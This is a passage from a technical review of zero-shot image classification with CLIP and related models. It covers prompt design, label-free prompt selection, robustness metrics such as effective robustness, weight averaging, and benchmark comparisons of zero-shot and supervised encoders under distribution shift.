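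2. Discard synonyms that the text encoder places closer to another class. "Big cat" is a poor name for a tiger if "tabby cat" is also on the list.
3. Count how many training captions contain each remaining synonym.
4. Put the most frequent one into the template.

Parashar and colleagues replace class names with synonyms that are more common in the training captions. "Cash machine", for example, becomes "ATM", which is ten times as frequent in LAION. They report that this change alone beat both hand-written templates and language-model descriptions over nine benchmarks. They also cite earlier work in which common English names worked better than Latin ones for recognising species, which is relevant to wildlife surveys. Counting synonyms requires the training captions, but OpenAI keeps CLIP's data secret, so a count from LAION is a substitute. The method can't help when a class has no common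 name, as may be true of some spare parts in a warehouse.

Ge and colleagues instead add words from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. For images with an uncertain prediction, they rewrite the names of the top five classes in the form "{child} which is a kind of {parent}", also trying the subtypes of each class. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 64.18% with bare class names to 67.78%. The gain over the 80-template ensemble was much smaller, from 68.48% to 68.86% on ImageNet, and accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. Gains over bare names often shrink like this because different improvements fix some of the same errors.

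### Descriptions and random words

A language model can also describe each class, producing prompts such as "a tiger, which has sharp claws". This should help when the class name alone gives little information about appearance. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025) tested it in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, using descriptions from Llama 3 and three small CLIP-type models. On a dataset of textures, the descriptions beat the standard templates by nearly 20 points in top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five best-scoring ones) for two of the models. The gain was this large partly because the templates performed poorly on that dataset. On a dataset of 102 flower species, a single template, "a photo of a {class}, a type of flower", often did better than the descriptions.

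WaffleCLIP (Roth and colleagues, 2023) appends random words or characters to a template and averages over many such prompts. The results of Metzen and colleagues imply that 100 of these prompts gave CLIP's ViT-B/16 an accuracy of about 68.2% on ImageNet and 61.9% on ImageNet-V2. OpenAI's 80 templates, which mention sketches, origami and blurry photos, score at most a few tenths of a point higher. Much of the benefit of a large ensemble on these two sets therefore seems to come from averaging rather than from what the prompts mean. A fair test of language-model descriptions compares them with the same number of random prompts, not with a single template.

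I would not extend this to satellite images, where the wording added about ten points of accuracy. Random words don't provide the information that the images were taken from space.

### Choosing prompts without labels

Someone with no labelled images can't simply try several templates and keep the best. One alternative is to let the images choose. Allingham and colleagues start from the idea that a suitable template produces high similarities: for each template, take every image's highest similarity to any class, and average over the images. Used alone, this score favours the wrong templates. For ImageNet, its top ten included "a example of a person practicing {}.", because words about people are common in web captions and people are common in photographs. The corrected method, zero-shot prompt ensembling (ZPE), therefore subtracts what each class sentence scores on average:

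$$\text{score}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_k\Bigl(v_n\cdot t_{p,k} - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(E^{\text{web}}_{p,k}+E^{\text{test}}_{p,k}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $E^{\text{web}}_{p,k}$ is the sentence's average similarity to 20,000 random LAION images, and $E^{\text{test}}_{p,k}$ is its average similarity to the test images. A softmax over the scores gives the template weights. For ImageNet-R, the highest weights went to templates a person would have chosen, such as "a drawing of a {}." and "a embroidered {}."

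ZPE's gains are small. With the pool of 247 templates and CLIP's ViT-B/16, it reached 68.56% on ImageNet, compared with 67.59% for equal weights and 68.31% for OpenAI's 80 templates. On the four shifted sets it averaged 59.36%, compared with 58.98% for the 80 templates. The method is also not entirely free of labels, because other researchers had tuned the templates in its pool on labelled images, in many cases for these same datasets, and a user with an unusual application has no such pool.

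AutoCLIP, by Metzen and colleagues, sets the weights separately for each image. It starts with equal weights and takes one step that increases $\log\sum_k \exp(s_k)$, a smooth version of the highest class score. Templates whose class sentences lie close to the image gain weight, and a fixed limit keeps the weight from concentrating on a few of them. AutoCLIP beat equal weights in 840 of 990 combinations of model, dataset and prompt set, and the average gain over all 990 was 0.45 points. The gain averaged 0.71 points on ImageNet-R and 0.11 on ImageNet-C, but accuracy fell by 0.24 points on EuroSAT, another satellite dataset. Metzen and colleagues suspect that CLIP's image vectors for EuroSAT carry too little information to show which template fits.

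Test-time prompt tuning changes the prompt itself. Shu, Nie and colleagues, in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, replace the words "a photo of a" by four vectors that the method can adjust freely. For each test image, it does the following:

1. Make 63 random crops of the image, resize them, and add the original, for 64 views.
2. Classify every view with the current prompt.
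3. Keep the most confident tenth of the views, since a crop may have missed the object altogether.
4. Average their class probabilities into $\bar{p}$ and compute the entropy, $-\sum_k \bar{p}_k\log\bar{p}_k$. It is low when the views agree on one class with high confidence.
5. Adjust the four vectors by one step that lowers the entropy, and classify the image with the new prompt.

The next table gives the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 in percent. CoOp, included for comparison, learns its prompt from 16 labelled ImageNet images per class, so it is not zero-shot.

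| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | Average of the four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 66.73 | 60.86 | 73.98 | 46.09 | 47.87 | 57.20 |
| 80 templates | 68.34 | 61.88 | 77.65 | 48.24 | 49.89 | 59.42 |
| CoOp | 71.51 | 64.20 | 75.21 | 47.99 | 49.71 | 59.28 |
| Test-time prompt tuning | 68.98 | 63.45 | 77.06 | 47.94 | 54.77 | 60.81 |

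Shu and colleagues report an average gain of 3.6 points over a single template on the shifted sets. The gain over the ensemble, which takes far less compute, is 1.4 points. Most of that gain comes from ImageNet-A, and the ensemble is slightly better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Tuning prompts on a labelled reference set may not improve accuracy on shifted sets. CoOp gains 3.2 points over the ensemble on ImageNet but nothing, on average, on the shifted sets.

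Lowering the entropy also makes the model more confident whether or not it is right, which is a problem when estimating accuracy from confidence. The method is slow as well. Metzen and colleagues measured 12.6 milliseconds per image for a large CLIP model and 14.2 with AutoCLIP, and they estimate that test-time prompt tuning would take close to a second.

### Using prompts to select features

*Zero-Shot Domain Generalisation via Prompt-Driven Feature Refinement* (Qiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Prefer, a method that uses prompts to select which coordinates of the image vector to use. GPT-4o lists 30 visual domains, such as "sketch" or "on grass", and describes each class in each domain. The text encoder turns these descriptions into vectors. For each coordinate, Prefer computes how strongly the descriptions agree with the plain prompt "a photo of a {class}" and how much they vary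 across the 30 domains. It then scores each class using only the coordinates with high agreement and low variance. Prefer needs no training and no images in advance.

With CLIP's ViT-B/16, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.6% on DomainNet and from 79.6% to 84.2% on OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in four styles. The largest gain, from 76.7% to 86.1%, came on VLCS, which combines photographs from four older datasets. With only five descriptions per class, Prefer did about as well as plain CLIP, and the gains levelled off at 25 to 35 descriptions.

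The main comparison leaves out an obvious baseline, a prompt ensemble that averages the same 30 descriptions. Without it, we can't tell how much selecting coordinates contributes.

The published formula multiplies the agreement of each coordinate by $\exp(-\text{variance})$, which should hardly change the ranking. The text vectors have length 1 and 512 coordinates, so the variance of a coordinate is on average at most 1/512, or about 0.002, and the factor for a typical coordinate is at least 0.998. Yet Qiao and colleagues report that adding this factor raised accuracy on VLCS from 81.8% to 86.1%. Perhaps their code rescales the variances first. It seems wise to treat the gain as provisional until someone reproduces it.

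### What theory says about prompts

Mehta and Harchaoui offer an explanation of what good prompts have to do. As before, $X$ is an image and $Y$ its class; $Z$ is a caption. A supervised model learns to go from $X$ to $Y$ directly. A zero-shot classifier goes through captions: pre-training links $X$ to $Z$, and the prompts link $Z$ to $Y$. Even with unlimited data, the detour has a cost. Up to a constant factor, the mean squared difference between the ideal direct predictor and the ideal indirect one is at most

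$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[I(X;Y\mid Z)\bigr]}_{\text{residual dependence}} + \underbrace{\lVert g_{\text{prompt}} - g_{\text{true}}\rVert^2}_{\text{prompt bias}} .$$

Residual dependence is the information an image gives about its class beyond what its caption gives. This dependence is large if, for example, captions of microscope slides say "tissue sample" and never mention tumours, and rewording the prompts does not reduce it. Prompt bias is the difference between $g_{\text{prompt}}$, the probability of a class given a caption as implied by the prompts, and $g_{\text{true}}$, the true probability. A third error, estimation error, comes from having finitely many training pairs and prompts.

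Sampling more prompts of the same kind reduces estimation error, with diminishing returns, but it does not change prompt bias. Reducing that bias requires a different kind of prompt, closer to the images' real captions.

To test the role of prompt bias, Mehta and Harchaoui used ImageNet photographs that still had their original Flickr captions. For three sets of 50 classes, they used captions of other images in each class as prompts. About ten captions per class were enough to match the 18 standard templates, and accuracy kept rising up to about 100 captions. In the best case, a ResNet-50 gained almost 15 points. The experiment helps diagnose prompt bias but isn't a practical way to write prompts, since collecting real captions for each class requires labelled images. The models were also small, with more room for improvement than the best current models.

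The theory can guide the writing of prompts, but it can't predict accuracy on an unlabelled set. It gives an upper bound on squared error, and both terms of the bound depend on the true relation between images, captions and classes. It also assumes that a test image would receive the same captions as a similar training image.

### Disagreement between prompts as a sign of error

If changing the template changes the predicted class, the prediction is probably unreliable. Ge and colleagues turned this into a test that needs no labels. They classify each image with bare class names, with the first 40 of OpenAI's templates, with the last 40, and with all 80. They also classify a mirrored copy of the image, and flag the image if any of the predictions differ.

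This works because a new template shifts every class's score a little, which changes the top class only if the runner-up's score was close. The highest raw similarity, a common alternative, ignores the runner-up. It also differs between classes for irrelevant reasons. For example, the ImageNet class with the highest average similarity is "fig", perhaps because "fig." often stands for "figure" in captions.

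Ge and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well each signal separates right from wrong predictions. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, consistency scored 0.84 and the highest similarity scored 0.67. The comparison would be more convincing if it included the softmax probability, which, unlike the highest similarity, takes the runner-up into account.

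They changed predictions only for flagged images, so we can also use their accuracies before and after the change to calculate what share of each set they flagged. The percentages below are for bare class names, and the second and fourth columns come from this calculation.

| Test set | Share flagged | Accuracy, flagged | Accuracy, not flagged | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21 | 21.6 | 76 | 64.2 |
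| ImageNet-V2 | 20 | 17.8 | 68 | 58.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 23 | 16.8 | 69 | 56.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27 | 13.7 | 56 | 44.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 37 | 10.1 | 36 | 26.1 |

(The accuracies on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are far below those of Allingham and colleagues for the same model. The likely reason is that Ge and colleagues let it choose among all 1,000 class names rather than 200.)

On every set, the model is much more likely to misclassify flagged images than unflagged ones, so the flagged images are good candidates for a human to check. But the share flagged is a poor estimate of the error rate. On ImageNet-A, the test flags 37% of the images, while the model gets 74% wrong, including most of the unflagged ones. All the templates use the same class names and image encoder, so they can produce the same mistake.

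### Prompts for BLIP

The experiments above used CLIP and close relatives such as LiT, so they provide little evidence of how sensitive BLIP is to wording. Its design does imply that templates and ensembles work just as they do for CLIP when BLIP compares separate image and text vectors. With the matching head, an ensemble has to average the matching scores instead of the text vectors. For 80 templates and 1,000 classes, that takes 80,000 passes for every image, so a handful of templates is more realistic.

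BLIP may work better with short, literal sentences like those its own captioner produces than with CLIP's templates, but this is a guess that needs testing. A change of wording could affect the two routes differently, so each should be measured separately.

### Mistakes that distort a comparison

The most common mistake is to choose prompts by their accuracy on the test set. OpenAI's templates were themselves tuned at length on labelled data, as Allingham and colleagues note, so ImageNet accuracy measured with them is slightly too high. The problem is worse with a small test set. Suppose that on 10% of 200 images, one of two templates is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies is then about 2.2 points, which is more than the difference in ImageNet accuracy between using one template and using 80. Choosing the best of 20 templates on those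 200 images would therefore mostly reflect chance. When there are enough labels, it is better to choose prompts on some of the images and report accuracy on the rest.

Giving one model better prompts than another can create or hide a difference between them. In tests by Allingham and colleagues, CLIP's ViT-B/32 scored 62.95% with the 80 templates and the stronger ViT-B/16 scored 63.94% with bare class names, a gap of one point. When both models use the 80 templates, the gap is 5.4 points. Using identical prompts is the simplest rule, but the LiT result on cars shows that this can still favour the model the prompts were written for. It is safer to compare the models under several prompt sets and check whether their ranking stays the same.

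Testing a single template doesn't show how much accuracy depends on the choice of template. A useful report gives the accuracy with bare class names, with each of several plausible templates, and with their ensemble, along with the exact wording and class names used. If accuracy on the shifted set ranges from 70% to 76% across reasonable templates, a two-point difference between models that were each tested with one template is weak evidence that either is better.

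## Comparing zero-shot and supervised models

Someone who just wants the better model for a shifted test set can compare the accuracy of the zero-shot and supervised models on that set. But this comparison doesn't show which model handles the shift better, because a model can do well on a shifted set just by being good at recognising objects in general.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* illustrates this with two models. One falls from 80% accuracy on the reference test set to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points while the first lost only 5. The size of a normal drop depends on the accuracy a model starts from, so we need to know what drop to expect from each model before comparing their drops.

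### Accuracy-on-the-line and effective robustness

The expected drop comes from an empirical regularity. The same study tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. Of these, 78 were standard models, from the early AlexNet to much newer networks, trained on ImageNet's usual training images with no special effort at robustness. On the logit scale, the reference and shifted accuracies of these 78 models fall near a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 1.00 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. This pattern is called accuracy-on-the-line, after the 2021 paper *Accuracy on the Line*. Over the years, better architectures had raised both accuracies but rarely moved models off the line.

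Effective robustness is the vertical distance from that line, converted back into percentage points. To compute it:

1. Choose baseline models that cover a wide range of reference accuracies.
2. Measure each one on the reference set and the shifted set, with the same list of classes.
3. Fit a straight line to the logits:

$$\text{logit}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = w\cdot\text{logit}(\text{reference accuracy}) + b$$

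4. Put the reference accuracy of the model of interest, $a_{\text{ref}}$, into the line and convert the result back into an accuracy:

$$\beta(a_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(w\cdot\text{logit}(a_{\text{ref}})+b)\bigr)}$$

5. Subtract this prediction from the model's measured shifted accuracy:

$$\text{effective robustness} = a_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(a_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the fit gives $w = 0.9$ and $b = -1.0$, and a zero-shot classifier has a reference accuracy of 76%. The logit of 0.76 is 1.153, so the line gives a logit of $0.9 \times 1.153 - 1.0 = 0.037$ on the shifted set, which corresponds to an accuracy of 50.9%. If the classifier scores 60% on that set, its effective robustness is 9.1 points.

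A supervised model that lies exactly on the line and has a reference accuracy of 90% has zero effective robustness, but its shifted accuracy is 72.7%, almost 13 points higher than the zero-shot classifier's. In this example, any model on the line with a reference accuracy above about 83% has higher shifted accuracy than the zero-shot classifier, despite having lower effective robustness. Much of the apparent disagreement about CLIP arises because some comparisons use effective robustness and others use shifted accuracy.

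The study therefore adds a second measure, relative robustness, for judging a change to a model:

$$\text{relative robustness} = a_{\text{shifted}}(\text{changed model}) - a_{\text{shifted}}(\text{original model})$$

Effective and relative robustness can have opposite signs. Adversarial training, which teaches a network with images altered slightly to fool it, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But the average relative robustness, computed for the ResNet-50 models, was -8.5 points. The networks did better on this test than their ordinary accuracy would predict, but adversarial training had lowered that accuracy so much that they still made more mistakes on the test than networks trained without it.

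The line bends sharply on ImageNet-A because of how that set was filtered. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 are near chance, while stronger ones improve steeply, so the study fitted two lines that meet at the ResNet-50. The baseline also represents standard models rather than the best supervised ones. Some networks with far more training data lay one or two points above the line, including one trained on a billion Instagram images, though another trained on 300 million labelled images from Google was 0.2 points below it. ImageNet is also closer to a supervised model's training data than to CLIP's, so later work computes effective robustness from several reference sets.

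### CLIP's result in 2021

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven shifted sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames. A supervised ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on the matching ImageNet classes. All the zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness and shrank the gap between reference and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

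The effect is easiest to see by comparing two models with the same ImageNet accuracy, because this requires no fitted line. The table gives scores in percent. The ResNet-101 scores come from Wang, Jia and colleagues, and the CLIP scores come from *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021), which lists OpenAI's results beside its own.

| Test set | Supervised ResNet-101 | Best CLIP model | Difference |
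|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.2 | 74.5 |

The ImageNet-A row exaggerates the difference because that dataset keeps only images that a ResNet misclassified. In the other rows, CLIP's advantage is modest on new photographs collected the way ImageNet was, but very large on drawings and oddly placed household objects.

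Part of CLIP's advantage on some test sets comes from its flexible class list, which is a real benefit to users but doesn't reflect better visual recognition. One of the video sets has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks. A supervised ImageNet model has to construct this class from "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver", whereas a CLIP user can write "person". Radford and colleagues found that writing class names to suit each set raised average effective robustness by 5 points, with most of the gain on a few sets. On ObjectNet, whose classes have closer counterparts in ImageNet, accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

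### What happens after training on ImageNet labels

If CLIP's robustness sat entirely in its image encoder, adding a supervised classifier on top should preserve it. Radford and colleagues tried this. They kept the encoder fixed and fitted a linear classifier to its image vectors, using ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Accuracy also rose on ImageNet-V2, but elsewhere it fell:

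| Test set | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 |
| ImageNet-R | -4.7 |
| ObjectNet | -3.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | -2.8 |
| ImageNet-A | -1.9 |

The changes on the two video sets were insignificant. Average accuracy over all seven shifted sets fell slightly, even though accuracy on ImageNet rose by an amount that Radford and colleagues equate with roughly three years of progress in the field.

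Training on only a few labels has a milder effect. With 16 labelled images per class, the linear classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. As the number of labels grew, effective robustness shrank until little remained. These classifiers learn their class boundaries from scratch, so the experiment mixes the effect of adding ImageNet's labels with that of removing the text descriptions.

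Pham and colleagues removed that ambiguity with BASIC, a larger relative of CLIP. They continued its original contrastive training on 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% of ImageNet's labelled images, using the class names as captions so that the text encoder stayed in use. As the number of labelled images increased, accuracy still rose on ImageNet and fell on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2. In the worst case, it rose 3 points on ImageNet and fell 8.3 points on ImageNet-R. They point out that overfitting to a small sample is a poor explanation, because the drop in accuracy grew as the sample did.

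Neither team claims to know the cause. Radford and colleagues stress that CLIP's robustness might come from its large and varied training data or from learning from language, and not necessarily from being trained without ImageNet's labels. Pham and colleagues call their result a correlation.

### Keeping robustness by averaging weights

Someone with labelled reference images would like the gain on the reference set without the loss elsewhere. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced a simple method for this, WiSE-FT (the name stands for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning):

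1. Take the zero-shot model, with weights $\theta_0$. The text vectors of the class sentences serve as its final layer.
2. Fine-tune it on the labelled images in the usual way, which gives weights $\theta_1$.
3. Average the two models weight by weight:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the zero-shot model and at $\alpha = 1$ the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network of the original size, so classifying an image costs no more than before. (Averaging the predictions of the two models would require running both.)

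The paper reports that the averaged model beats both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model under distribution shift. It can also beat the fine-tuned model on the reference distribution, even though fine-tuning directly optimises for that distribution. The method also worked on ALIGN, Google's counterpart to CLIP, and on a model trained without contrastive image-text pairs.

The paper compared averaging with other ways of staying close to the zero-shot model, such as a penalty on $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ during fine-tuning. Only methods that average weights, including a running average over all the steps of fine-tuning, reached the best combinations of reference and shifted accuracy. Small changes to the fine-tuning settings also substantially changed robustness, so a single fine-tuned model is weak evidence about what fine-tuning does in general.

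Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally gives a useless model, so it is a little surprising that averaging works here. The usual explanation is that a fine-tuned model stays in the same "basin" as the model it started from, a region of weights where the error is low throughout. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) proposes a different fine-tuning method and suggests that its weights may leave the basin, in which case there is no reason to expect the weights in between to be good.

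Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. Accuracy on the reference set doesn't show how well a value works on the shifted images, and a shifted test set used to choose $\alpha$ is no longer a fair test. Without spare labelled images from the shifted source, it seems best to fix $\alpha$ in advance, at 0.5 for example, and report the accuracy at 0 and 1 as well.

### Where supervised models win

The 2021 comparison was between CLIP's best model and a ResNet-101, which was far from the best supervised model available. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, used stronger supervised models. They compared supervised and CLIP versions of two architectures of nearly equal size, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B. The supervised versions were trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger labelled collection than ImageNet, and then fine-tuned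 on ImageNet. Both reached 85.5% accuracy. The CLIP versions, trained on LAION-400M, reached 67.0% and 66.3%.

Supervised models were more accurate than CLIP on most of the ImageNet variants, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. CLIP was more accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Vishniakov and colleagues think the supervised models benefit from having been fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes, which all the variants use. They also note that CLIP models trained on larger datasets might do better.

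Another of their experiments may help explain CLIP's two wins. They showed the models pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The CLIP versions went by shape more often than the supervised versions, by 7% for one architecture and 12% for the other. A sketch keeps an object's shape but discards most of its texture, so a model that relies on shape should lose less accuracy on sketches. But the CLIP models still followed texture in over half of these decisions, so reliance on shape can only be part of the explanation.

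The benchmark by Wang, Jia and colleagues also pairs models with the same type of image encoder, and it includes synthetic shifts. Scores for two of these pairs are below, in percent. Stylized ImageNet repaints ImageNet photographs in the style of paintings, and the ImageNet-C score is the mean over 15 corruptions and five severities.

| Test set | ViT-B/16, supervised | ViT-B/16, CLIP | ResNet-50, supervised | ResNet-50, CLIP |
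|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.2 | 68.4 | 76.1 | 59.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 74.1 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 52.6 |
| ObjectNet | 51.1 | 53.5 | 35.8 | 39.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.1 | 48.5 | 22.2 | 35.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 50.9 | 77.8 | 35.1 | 60.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.6 | 49.4 | 0.8 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 60.1 | 43.9 | 39.2 | 26.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 36.4 | 25.8 | 20.2 | 12.7 |

(The benchmark contains two ImageNet scores for CLIP's ViT-B/16, 66.9% and 68.4%. They look like the results with one prompt template and with 80. The higher one is used here because the score on ImageNet-R also fits 80 templates.)

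On the artificial distortions, CLIP scores 8 to 16 points lower than the supervised model in every comparison. Wang, Jia and colleagues conclude that CLIP fails to improve robustness to synthetic shifts. They describe its effective robustness as comparable to that of supervised models and its relative robustness as considerably worse. They use "relative robustness" to mean CLIP's score minus that of the supervised model with the same encoder type, which stretches the original definition because CLIP isn't a modified version of that model.

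Their figures don't show that noise and blur hurt CLIP more than a supervised model of equal ImageNet accuracy. CLIP's ViT-B/32 is almost 13 points less accurate than the supervised ResNet-50 on clean images (63.4% against 76.1%), but about a point more accurate on ImageNet-C (40.3% against 39.2%). This comparison favors CLIP, however, because vision transformers seem to handle corruptions better than ResNets do. The supervised ViT-B/32 is about a point more accurate than the supervised ResNet-101 on clean images and nearly 7 points more accurate on corrupted ones. A fair test would compare CLIP with supervised transformers that have an ImageNet accuracy of 60 to 70%, and this benchmark has none.

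### How both results can be true

The studies hold different things constant. Radford and colleagues compare models with equal ImageNet accuracy, so a large CLIP model is compared with a modest supervised one. Vishniakov and colleagues, and Wang, Jia and colleagues, compare encoders of similar size, so the supervised model is about 15 to 19 points more accurate on ImageNet. CLIP can lie far above the line of standard models and still be less accurate out of distribution than a supervised model further along that line.

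On ImageNet-V2, CLIP beats the ResNet-101 by 5.8 points when both have an ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%, but the supervised model beats CLIP by 11.6 points when both models are ViT-B/16s. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP is more accurate in both comparisons because its effective robustness is large enough to make up for its lower ImageNet accuracy.

Ratios can mislead in the same way, because a model with a lower ratio can still make more errors. On ImageNet photographs labelled by pose, lighting and similar factors, Vishniakov and colleagues divide a model's error rate for each factor by its overall error rate, and CLIP has the lower ratios. But a supervised model with an overall error rate of 14.5% and a ratio of 2 gets 29% of the difficult images wrong, while a CLIP model with an overall error rate of 33% and a ratio of 1.5 gets nearly 50% wrong.

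Models should therefore be chosen by their accuracy on shifted data. Effective robustness is useful for finding out whether a training method or dataset helps with shifts beyond making the model more accurate in general. None of these comparisons covers the choice facing someone with a warehouse camera. There may be no supervised model for the warehouse's classes until someone labels images, and that model's accuracy will depend on how many they label.

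### Scores of newer encoders

CLIP-type models have improved a great deal since these comparisons. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent, with one supervised model for scale.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | A | R | Sketch | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 77.2 | 88.9 | 60.2 | OpenAI |
| BASIC-L | 85.7 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 95.7 | 76.1 | Google |
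| CoCa | 86.3 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 77.6 | Google |
| DFN-H | 84.3 | 78.3 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 93.6 | 73.3 | EVA's developers |
| EVA 18B | 83.9 | 78.2 | 83.6 | 88.9 | 95.6 | 74.3 | EVA's developers |
| SigLIP 2, B/16 | 78.2 | 71.4 | 73.6 | 55.0 | 91.7 | 68.9 | Google; Meta for A, R and Sketch |
| SigLIP 2, g | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 | Google; Meta for A, R and Sketch |
| Perception Encoder, B | 78.4 | 71.7 | 71.9 | 62.4 | 88.7 | 66.1 | Meta |
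| Perception Encoder, G | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 | Meta |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 84.2 | 74.1 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 38.1 | Wang, Jia and colleagues |

Most of the figures come from a comparison in Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced the two models of that name and collected other teams' results. Tschannen and colleagues had reported SigLIP 2 only on ImageNet, ImageNet-ReaL, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, so Meta ran the remaining tests. So in nearly every row, the people who tested the model had built either it or a competitor. Resolution also varies, from 224 pixels for BASIC-L to 576 for CoCa, and higher resolution generally improves accuracy.

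The small SigLIP 2 model gives a different result on natural shifts from the 2024 benchmark. Its image encoder is the same type and size as the supervised ViT-B/16 in the last row. It is still behind that model on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but ahead on the other four sets, by 4 points on ImageNet-A and by 41 on ImageNet-R. Different teams measured the two models, but this probably matters little here, because Wang, Jia and colleagues and Tschannen and colleagues report similar ObjectNet accuracy for CLIP's ViT-B/16 (53.5% and 55.3%, respectively). A stronger supervised ViT-B/16, like the one Vishniakov and colleagues used, would narrow some of these gaps. The table has no scores on artificial corruptions, so it doesn't show whether CLIP's losses on ImageNet-C still hold for newer models.

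Pham and colleagues plotted ImageNet accuracy against average accuracy on the five shifted sets, extended the curve for zero-shot models, and predicted that the two would be equal at an ImageNet accuracy of about 91%. The largest Perception Encoder has only 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet, but it already averages more than that on the shifted sets, at 86.8%. Shifts still lower its accuracy, but the average hides this because ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and the usual version of ObjectNet have shorter class lists, which makes them easier. On the two sets that use the full list, the model is 5.2 points (ImageNet-V2) and 8.9 points (ImageNet-Sketch) below its ImageNet accuracy. When Meta's team tested it on all 313 classes of ObjectNet, its accuracy dropped from 88.2% to 79.0%.

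Published averages also need checking because some include ImageNet itself. The average in the Perception Encoder comparison does, and so does the 84.3% that Pham and colleagues give in their summary as BASIC's average on five shifted sets. The five scores alone average 84.1%. The difference is small for these models, but it would be large for a supervised model whose accuracy drops sharply on the shifted sets.

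ImageNet accuracy also poorly predicts how zero-shot models rank on the harder sets. DFN is a CLIP-type model whose developers used a separate network to filter its training pairs. Tschannen and colleagues report that DFN's ViT-L/14 scores 82.2% on ImageNet and 74.8% on ObjectNet, while a SigLIP 2 model of similar size scores 82.5% and 83.0%. They note that DFN's developers fine-tuned the filtering network on ImageNet, among other data. If the filter favoured pairs that resemble ImageNet, DFN would gain more on ImageNet than on ObjectNet. This explanation is a guess, though a larger DFN model shows the same pattern.

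ImageNet's labels can affect a zero-shot model in other ways too. BASIC's training data includes 5 billion images from JFT, Google's internal labelled collection, with the labels turned into captions. *Perception Encoder* describes JFT as probably tuned for ImageNet. None of these models trained on ImageNet's labelled images themselves, but some trained on data that others had shaped with ImageNet in mind.

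Developers have also begun to use the shifted sets when building models. Meta's team judged each change to its training method by average accuracy on these sets as well as on ImageNet. A new way of encoding positions within the image raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points and the robustness average by 0.9. Heavier cropping, changes of brightness and mirrored images added 2.4 points on ObjectNet, and a final round of training on captioned videos raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 91.2% to 92.6%, while ImageNet accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. These may well be real improvements in robustness, but after so many decisions based on the same sets, the scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new images of the same kind. Small differences between the top models also mean little, because the margin of error on ImageNet-V2, with its 10,000 images, is about 0.8 points either way,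 and the largest SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder models are 0.4 points apart.

Supervised models are still more accurate than zero-shot models on ImageNet itself. Pham and colleagues cite a supervised network that had reached 90.9% by 2021, more than any zero-shot score in the table. The Perception Encoder's image encoder reaches 89.5% with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, 4.1 points above its zero-shot accuracy, and 89.8% with a slightly more complex classifier. Meta's team reports these supervised results for ImageNet only. For CLIP in 2021, a gain twice as large as those 4.1 points did not improve average accuracy on the shifted sets, so the Perception Encoder's gain may not carry over to them either.

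## Testing whether training data explains the robustness

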